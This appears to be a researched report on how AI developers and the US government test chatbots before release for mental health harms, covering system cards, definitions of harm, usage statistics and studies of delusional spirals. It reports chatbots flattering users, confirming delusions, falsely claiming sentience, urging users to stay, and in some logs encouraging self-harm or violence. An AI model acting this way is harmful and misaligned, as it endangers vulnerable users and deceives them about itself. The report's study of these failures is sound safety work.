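# Testing AI Models for Mental Health Harms Before Release, and Whether Transparency Is Enough

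## Release testing of AI models and why mental health entered it

Pre-deployment evaluation, or release testing, means testing an AI model's abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first used it mainly to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attack. Since late 2025, some of them have also tested how a model responds to users who are suicidal, delusional or emotionally dependent on it. These mental health tests examine how the model's replies might harm the user, whereas weapons tests examine how a user could harm others with the model's help.

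### From training to release

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers until it follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps a fairly consistent manner. During training, they save versions of the model, called checkpoints. Some tests run on a late checkpoint rather than the final one, so a published score may describe a slightly older version than the one people use.

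The developer's staff do most of the testing. They give the model prompts or whole conversations and score its replies, often using a second language model. Outside specialists test some models under contract, and government bodies test some by agreement. The company then decides whether to release the model, train it further or add safeguards. Before a full launch, it may also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their conversations with those of people still on the old one.

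When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's test results and safeguards in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a short supplement to the GPT-5 card. Most of it is scores on test conversations in which a model might produce something OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or sexual material. A higher score means the model broke OpenAI's policy less often. OpenAI built these conversations from cases its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The card also covers the models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), their handling of images, and severe risks.

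That last section applies OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.1 models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, and so kept the safeguards that this level requires. It judged that they had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in the other two areas it looked at, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

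OpenAI treats mental health differently in the same card, listing it and emotional reliance on the chatbot among the baseline tests, which compare each new model with the one before. Both GPT-5.1 models scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than their immediate predecessors, although A/B testing pointed to an improvement for one of them. OpenAI released both and promised further work. The card gives no emotional reliance score that would have delayed the release.

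Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks probably came first because they could cause harm on a large scale and are easier to test in a laboratory. Someone who used a model to spread a pathogen or shut down a power grid could injure thousands of people who had never used the model, and correcting the model later would not undo the harm. Evaluators can check whether a model knows a step in a dangerous procedure, or can break into a practice network, without knowing anything about the user. Mental health testers have to know or invent the user, because a reply that comforts one person may deepen another's delusion. Governments also had their own interest in weapons and hacking, and they hold classified knowledge that helps testers judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct. When the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, it named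 biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of what to test for before release.

### The model and the product built on it

The model is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns incoming text into a reply. The product is the app or website that a person opens. A developer can change much of the product without retraining the model. It writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It may add memory, which stores details from earlier chats and feeds them into later ones. It can also use classifiers, separate programs that label messages by type and severity, to block a reply or send the conversation to another model. It can display a crisis banner, an on-screen notice with a helpline number.

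OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes protections in both ChatGPT's model and the system around it. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. It also trains them to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to help, including the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Outside the model, classifiers block replies that go against its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. The app also suggests a break during very long sessions. If the system detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account, or contact the police if the threat is serious and imminent. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

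Each part can fail separately. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. The company also found that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. Testing only single replies would miss the decline over a long conversation, and testing the model alone would miss the classifier errors because the classifiers are separate from the model.

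Test results for a product also may not apply to the same model in another app. Developers sell access to their models to other companies, which write their own system prompts and build their own apps. A model that scored well inside ChatGPT may reach people through a companion app that lacks ChatGPT's banners and break reminders. Even within ChatGPT, one conversation can use two models, because the automatic setting for GPT-5.1 picks a model for each query. A test result means little unless the reader knows whether the testers tested the model or the product, and with which settings.

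### Testing by the US government

The US federal government tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the administration's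 priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Government evaluators may examine a model before and after its release, and may do joint research with the developer. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the work can move into classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the model's full capabilities. That makes sense for a weapons test, where the worry is an expert attacker who gets past the safeguards. It would often be the wrong test for mental health harms, because a distressed person usually uses the product with its safeguards on.

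Neither the May announcement nor the centre's current description of its work mentions mental health. The current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name the centre took later in 2026. In it, NIST commits its evaluators to assessing "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

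Federal policy has changed several times since May, mostly because of concerns about hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which required agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". How a model treats suicidal users does not affect this decision. Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

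The White House finalised the framework in August, and Stanciuc (2026) described it in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* as a test of hacking capabilities. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that the models be assessed by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. The argument concerns cyber tests, but it applies equally to a company that writes and marks its own mental health test.

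On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

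The testing centre is in a weak position. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which worries critics who want its findings to stay independent. The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. But on 24 November the centre released draft guidance for public comment, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and "SI" stands for super intelligence.

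### How mental health joined the agenda

Concern about mental health came from products already in use, and almost all of the early testing was the companies' own.

- **April 2025:** OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and reported that undesirable responses in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common than with GPT-4o.
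- **26 August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.
- **26 August 2025:** In a post that referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.
- **September 2025:** The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion-style chatbots on children and teenagers.
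- **October 2025:** California enacted a law on companion chatbots, AI systems with human-like responses that can sustain a relationship across conversations.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the baseline tests that it runs before a release.
- **12 November 2025:** OpenAI published scores on those tests for GPT-5.1, covering signs of delusion, psychosis and mania as well as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.
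- **January 2026:** California's companion chatbot law took effect.
- **May 2026:** CAISI extended its agreements to five developers, with national security as their stated subject.

Companies now run these tests voluntarily and write the reports themselves, which leaves three questions open. Should release tests cover psychological harm, and should a bad result be able to stop a release? What must developers disclose about their tests, safeguards and incidents so that others can check the results? Does disclosure protect people, especially those a chatbot is already harming, or does protecting them require other legal duties, like those at issue in the Raine lawsuit and in legislation such as Adam's Law?

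## What counts as psychological harm from a chatbot

A test for psychological harm needs a definition of it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some use "harm" for a poor answer or a model's habit of flattering people. Others reserve it for an injury such as a psychotic episode, and still others extend it to a slight fall in life satisfaction. A bad reply, a risk-relevant behaviour, a psychological harm and lower wellbeing are different things and need different kinds of evidence.

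### Four things that people call harm

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages with their porch light, and the chatbot replies that he is right to be suspicious. The reply is bad in the sense that it falls short of a standard for good answers, such as what a clinician would say. Reviewers can establish that from the text alone if they have a written standard and mostly agree on how to apply it. But they can't tell from the text whether the reply harmed the man, who may have dismissed it.

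A model that often affirms or elaborates a user's false and fixed beliefs shows delusion reinforcement. This is a risk-relevant behaviour, meaning something a model does that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, whether or not harm follows. Evaluators establish it by counting how often it occurs over many conversations. They also need a reason to think that it leads to harm. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned people to chatbots with and without the behaviour, but deliberately exposing people to delusion reinforcement would be unethical.

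Psychological harm is a lasting or serious worsening of a person's mental state or functioning. The man is harmed if he stops sleeping, confronts his neighbours and loses his job. Evidence of harm has to come from a clinical examination, medical records or a validated questionnaire that he filled in before and after using the chatbot. Showing that the chatbot caused the harm is harder, because someone has to estimate how he would have fared without the chatbot. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a more cautious term for bad outcomes that coincide with chatbot use, and criticises the label "AI-induced psychosis" for implying a cause that the evidence does not support.

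Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them. It can fall without any clinical harm, such as when someone enjoys life a little less than last year. Reported wellbeing can also rise while a person comes to harm, because people in a manic episode may feel wonderful. Researchers mostly track wellbeing with repeated questionnaires. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) separates psychometric scales, which measure an individual's traits and states, from psychosocial scales, which measure how that person functions among other people.

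People draw the line between harm and low wellbeing in different places. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* defines "digital psychological harm" as a continuum of distress from destabilising AI interactions, including worry, shame and low mood. A definition this broad catches early trouble, but it makes harm very common and hard to tell from an ordinary bad day.

Psychotherapy has had the same problem defining harm for longer, because good therapy can make people feel worse for a while, for instance when they confront a painful memory. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how therapy researchers distinguish between any burdensome event during treatment, side effects of treatment done correctly, and damage from a therapist's mistakes. Estimates of how often therapy with a human produces adverse events run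 from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition and the method. Counts of chatbot harm will vary in the same way until researchers agree on what counts as harm.

### What wellbeing is

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats health as only one part of wellbeing and sorts theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds perfectionist theories, which define a good life by virtue and the exercise of human capacities.

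AI companions make the dispute practical. A well-known objection to hedonism involves an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked for the rest of their lives, as long as they stayed plugged into it. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want real friends and achievements as well as the feeling of having them. A chatbot that gives a lonely person the feeling of friendship raises a milder version of the same question, which is whether the feeling is enough.

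Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing. They define wellbeing, in a non-clinical sense, by whether an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than by their mood at the time. For example, an athlete may be doing well despite the pain of training, and a smoker may enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit. The outcomes they would measure include regret, progress towards the user's own goals, and better relationships. Their approach suits desire and objective list theorists better than strict hedonists, so it does not entirely avoid the dispute.

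Questionnaires also reflect different views of what wellbeing is. Some measure only mood and satisfaction. Others count loneliness, a sense of belonging and support from other people as parts of wellbeing, so they are designed to give a lower score to someone who is cheerful but has little contact with others.

### A review of 119 papers

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to list the harms. The reviewers searched five databases, found 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 32 were conceptual papers, which discuss possible harms without new data. The reviewers drew 22 kinds of harm or risk from those 32 and sorted them into five groups, putting some kinds in more than one.

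| Group in the review | Examples | What the examples mostly are |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological | Worsened suicidal thinking or psychosis, addiction, manipulation | Harms to users, mixed with chatbot behaviours |
| Behavioural and relational | Emotional dependence, mistaking a chatbot for a therapist | Harms and steps towards them |
| Cognitive and educational | Overreliance on chatbots for thinking, effects on children's development | Harms to functioning |
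| Safety failures in replies | False information, bias, sycophancy | Bad replies and risk-relevant behaviours |
| Governance, privacy and structure | Leaks of sensitive data, sudden shutdown of a service | Conditions that make harm more likely |

"22 harms" overstates what the list contains, because Diel and colleagues describe the last two groups as technological and structural factors that may lead to harm. The items raised in the most papers, privacy (13 papers), false information (12) and bias (12), all belong to those two groups. Nine papers raised the danger to people who are suicidal or severely ill. These counts reflect what authors worry about. How often the harms occur and what they do to users "remain similarly unclear", according to the review.

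The other 87 papers cover particular topics, and the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for cognitive overreliance, where experiments found that people who had handed a task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks, although results for critical thinking conflict. Most research on emotional dependence compares people at a single moment, so it cannot distinguish cause from effect. One study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were conceptual. Of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 scored replies to invented cases, so they could identify bad replies but could not show whether users were harmed.

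The team left out research on benefits, did not grade the quality of the studies, and agreed only moderately on which papers to include. They also warn against treating every bond with a chatbot as a disorder, since some people benefit from theirs. One team member, the psychiatrist John Torous, says in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI causes nor methods to measure them.

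### Measuring risk instead of harm

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that developers should detect narrowly defined model behaviours and watch how these build up, instead of trying to detect harm in chat logs.

They argue that no single reply can count as harmful by itself. An affectionate sentence may be harmless once but damaging when a chatbot repeats it every night for months. Its effect also depends on who reads it and what is happening in their life. A monitoring system has access to the model's replies but not to this information, and the developer can change how the model behaves.

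The team chose eight behaviours that have a plausible path to harm and that a reader can recognise in one reply. In four of them the model presents itself as human-like:

- claiming to be conscious, or to want freedom or continued existence
- claiming a human life story, such as a childhood or a family
- claiming a body, or that it can see or touch the user's surroundings
- claiming real emotions, beyond pleasantries such as "happy to help"

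The other four concern how it relates to the user:

- asking the user to stay or come back because the model needs them
- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence or consequences
- helping the user spy on someone or expose their private information

To build detectors, the researchers generated 47,062 replies from several commercial models. An automated judge, a language model that scores text against a written rubric, labelled each reply for the eight behaviours. One human annotator checked a selected sample and agreed with 92.4% of the labels. In the best detector, a classifier that takes little compute picked out suspicious replies, and the judge then confirmed or rejected them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of its detections were correct, and it found 76% of the cases that the human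 had marked. It did worst on claims of emotion. On WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the classifier cut the number of calls to the judge by 97.1%.

The researchers then looked for patterns over time in 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. If a behaviour appeared in one reply, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next. The highest figure was for asking the user to stay. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply. A developer could therefore investigate clusters of detections and set aside isolated ones.

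A cluster of these behaviours does not show that a user was harmed. Some clustering would appear even if nothing escalated, because some conversations have an intimate tone throughout and others never do. Akpinar and colleagues did not measure what happened to the users, and they warn against using detections to judge any individual. Their list of eight behaviours also has gaps, partly because they chose ones that are easy to spot in a single reply. It would miss both a model that calmly confirms the man's theory about the porch light, without promising to agree with him in future, and a poor answer to someone in a suicidal crisis. The method could help developers notice when a model is becoming more clingy, but it cannot replace tests for delusion and suicide risk.

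*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fills some of the gaps with a benchmark that also scores flattery and going along with questionable beliefs. Its rules came from published research and discussions with psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Choosing which behaviours to count is partly a judgement about how chatbots ought to act, as the Microsoft team also acknowledges.

### Acute and gradual harm

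Acute harms are emergencies such as a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or mania. They are easier to recognise than gradual harms because they often bring the person to a hospital, but they are harder to attribute to a chatbot. The title of one case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, includes two possible contributors, substance use and the chatbot.

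Steenstra and colleagues separate three things a test might look for. An acute crisis appears in the conversation itself, for example when a user states a clear intention to die. Warning signs are changes in the user's state, such as growing hopelessness, that may or may not lead to harm. Adverse outcomes, such as relapse, isolation and suicide, happen afterwards in the person's life. A chatbot can respond correctly to a crisis and still contribute to a bad outcome later, through many small failures that aren't apparent in any single reply.

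Gradual harms include emotional reliance, isolation and weakened judgment. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces other relationships or impairs daily life. It can grow while each conversation seems pleasant and harmless. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied an early stage of it in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship with some people, and cooler with others.

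The trial measured "liking" (how pleasant people found the model) separately from "wanting" (how much they sought it out or felt sad when a conversation ended). People at first found the warmer models much more engaging, but that advantage shrank by 62% over the month while their sadness at parting grew. About 23% of all participants came to want their model more while liking it less, and the warmer models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. The warmer models had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. In this sample of the general population, the trial therefore found a pattern that could lead to emotional reliance, but no psychological harm from the warmer models within four weeks.

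A chatbot that agrees too readily can also weaken a person's judgment. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the chatbot and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

Gradual harm can end in acute harm. In press accounts that Anderson and colleagues draw on, families describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and grandiose ideas before someone called the emergency services. A test that covers only the final crisis would miss the earlier period, when a different reply from the chatbot might have helped.

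### Why warmth helps one user and harms another

Therapists validate a patient's feelings and also challenge distorted beliefs. *Fatal deception* takes this point from dialectical behaviour therapy, which pairs acceptance with work on change, and argues that validation without any challenge can reinforce the illness. If a chatbot tells the man who suspects his neighbours "That sounds frightening", it acknowledges his feelings, but if it says "You are right to be frightened of them", it endorses his belief and gives him more evidence for it. Someone grieving a parent may need only acknowledgement, and loses little if the chatbot also agrees with everything else they say.

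The distinction may not protect everyone. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, feeling understood may itself lead a person to trust the chatbot over other sources, no matter what the chatbot validates. Users in mental health settings rate kind, validating replies positively, so their ratings would not reveal the problem.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users, which were language models told to play people with different vulnerabilities and aims. The level and type of risk depended on the combination of vulnerability, aim and chatbot, so a model's average score could hide a serious problem for one group of users. Real people vary even more, and *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) notes that research has not yet explained why the same system leads to such different outcomes for different users.

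### Three hard cases

Clinical and autonomy-based standards for judging psychological harm often conflict. The clinical standard is whether a person's symptoms or functioning are getting worse. The autonomy standard is whether the person understands what they are doing, endorses it on reflection and could stop.

A lonely user might feel better after talking to a chatbot but see fewer friends. A clinician would look beyond his mood and ask whether he still works, sleeps and answers the phone, and whether he becomes distressed when the app is down. The chatbot could have caused him to see fewer friends, or depression could have led him both to withdraw and to use the chatbot. If he is functioning well, there is no psychological harm under the definition above, though his wellbeing may be lower on a theory that values friendship for its own sake.

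The best long-term evidence gives some reason for concern. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who still used it heavily, confided in it or treated it as a companion tended to report lower wellbeing and less time with people in person, though the links were small. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which came first. Their questionnaire also counted belonging and social support as parts of wellbeing, so some link between wellbeing and time with people was almost inevitable.

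On the autonomy reading, the man may spend his evenings as he likes, and his old friends may have been poor company. But he needs to know what he is giving up, and the loss may be hard to notice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with the model ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A non-randomised comparison with people who had used the model only once suggested that the emotional-topics group had stayed level while the politics group improved. If that is right, the emotional-topics group missed a gain, which is a reason to tell users about the trade-off but a weak reason to say that the chatbot injured them.

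A distressed user might ask a chatbot for a short story about suicide. Adults write about suicide out of grief, for a novel, or to put a feeling into words. Someone who puts autonomy first would object to refusing the request and treating the user as a patient just because of the subject. But a person in a crisis may want something that they would reject a week later, so respect for their choices is also a reason to ask how they are before writing the story.

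The same story could relieve one person and help another rehearse suicide. Much depends on what the user has already said and whether the story presents death as a solution. If the user has clearly expressed an intention to die, their safety matters more than the request for fiction. Steenstra and colleagues' plan for such a crisis is to assess the danger, calm the situation, recommend emergency services and bring in a human. Without such signs, painful feelings during the writing are not a harm in themselves.

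The same story might therefore be acceptable fiction for one user and a bad reply for another. Automated detectors are poor at making this distinction. Akpinar and colleagues left out prompts that openly asked for creative writing or role-play, to measure how the model behaves when it speaks as itself. When they ran their detectors on chats from the companion app Replika, the automated judge flagged many replies for claiming to have a body, and most of those replies contained role-play stage directions.

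The argument from autonomy looks simplest when a user freely chooses a romantic companion, because an informed adult wants this and harms nobody. The benchmark rules from Huang and colleagues allow for this choice by treating limits on emotional talk as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. Many people also use companions for ordinary reasons. In a survey of 404 regular users reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing.

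The product affects how free the choice remains. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) followed 16 young adults with current or past AI partners through diaries and interviews. The chatbots raised the emotional intensity of the relationship, asked to be cared for and coaxed users to keep talking. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it describes pressure that users did not choose by signing up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of using a warmer model increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, so a later choice to use a companion may partly result from the earlier exposure.

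A clinician has no reason to treat a romance with a chatbot as an illness in itself. The signs of harm would be neglected duties, withdrawal from other people, or an inability to stop despite wanting to. Even a user with none of these signs depends on a company that can alter or remove the partner, and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites research that such changes make these relationships less emotionally safe than people assume. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users. Diel and colleagues recount that these users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and that some tried to rebuild the same partner in another chatbot.

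## How often harm occurs and how much of it chatbots cause

Most public statistics on chatbots and mental health are counts of people who seem unwell while using a chatbot. Some of them would have been unwell anyway, and others may be better off for having used it. Measuring how much harm chatbots cause requires comparing users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. Studies that make this comparison have been short and have mostly measured loneliness and attachment.

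### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week and outlines the method. Staff wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation and asked outside clinicians to review them. Staff then used a detection system to look for matching conversations in real traffic.

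| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages to numbers of people using 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's approximate total at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the total above 900 million but gave no new percentages, so the last column is calculated as if the percentages had not changed. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show signs of several problems.

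Rare problems are hard to count because a detector that catches most true cases will also flag some healthy people, and healthy people vastly outnumber ill ones. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag about 630 people correctly and 1,000 wrongly. The total of 1,630 would be more than double the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it published neither its error rates nor a correction for them. Detectors also miss some people, such as those who use a euphemism for suicide or never mention it to a chatbot.

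### Newer figures from developers

Anthropic has published more recent figures for its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated judges to score 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1,140, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. In 0.048%, or about 720, there were signs that the user's view had become distorted, such as the user having acted on a false belief. About one conversation in 300 came from someone who seemed severely vulnerable, such as a person in an acute crisis.

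These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic counted conversations, so someone who had twenty that week was counted twenty times, and its severe category includes both delusions and ordinary fabrication. Sharma and colleagues think 0.048% is probably a minimum, because a user who later acts on a false belief may never come back to mention it. But errors by the judge could also make the figure too high. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, so it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe.

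The risk also varied widely by type of use. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, the risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different users were sending feedback.

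OpenAI's latest figures for teenagers measure time spent on ChatGPT, not distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break.

### Why these figures do not show cause

A figure like 0.15% for suicidal planning is high or low only in relation to what one would expect without ChatGPT. In recent years, the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health has found that about 5% of adults seriously think about suicide in a given year, and that between 1% and 2% make a plan. To compare this with OpenAI's estimate, one has to turn a yearly share into a weekly one:

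weekly share = yearly share × (weeks affected ÷ 52) × share who tell the chatbot

A yearly share of 1.5% would match OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% if people who make a suicide plan stay in that state for about five weeks of the year and all of them tell ChatGPT each week. If only half tell it, the period would have to be about ten weeks. If the period is two weeks and everyone tells ChatGPT, the expected weekly share is only 0.06%, and OpenAI's estimate looks high. OpenAI's data do not show which assumption is right. ChatGPT's users also differ from American adults in age and nationality, and OpenAI's category does not match the survey's question.

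The comparison for psychosis seems to point the other way. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 (0.33%) has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together. But many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, and some don't use ChatGPT or don't tell it what they believe, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT protects people from psychosis.

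Even a perfectly accurate count would be compatible with opposite conclusions about cause. At 0.15%, OpenAI would find 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning in every million weekly users. Three invented situations all produce that number:

| Situation | People who would show signs without ChatGPT | Change due to ChatGPT | People OpenAI would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no effect | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
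| ChatGPT does net harm | 1,300 | +200 | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT does net good | 1,800 | −300 | 1,500 |

OpenAI can observe only the last column. Estimating the other columns requires a comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or who used a version that behaves differently. People who choose not to use it are a poor comparison, because unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use of AI. In the study of 3,843 adolescents mentioned earlier, anxiety and depression likewise came before dependence on chatbots.

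Random assignment solves this problem because each user's chatbot is chosen by chance. Developers already divide users into groups for A/B tests, so they could compare how often signs of distress appear in each group over the following weeks.

### Chat logs from 19 people who report harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the full conversations of 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team found them through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

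The researchers read the logs and defined 28 codes, or types of message. Some apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient. A language model then checked every message against the codes. In a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

The model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages.

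Two of the researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent, which suggests that unchecked counts may include many false alarms. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

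These percentages describe 19 people who came forward because of harm, so they don't measure how common such conversations are. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so every log they studied had some by design. All 19 users expressed a bond with the chatbot, but so do many contented users of companion apps. To learn whether such a bond is a warning sign, researchers would need to apply the same codes to logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. If the chatbots claimed to be sentient just as often in those logs, the claim would not help predict who is in danger.

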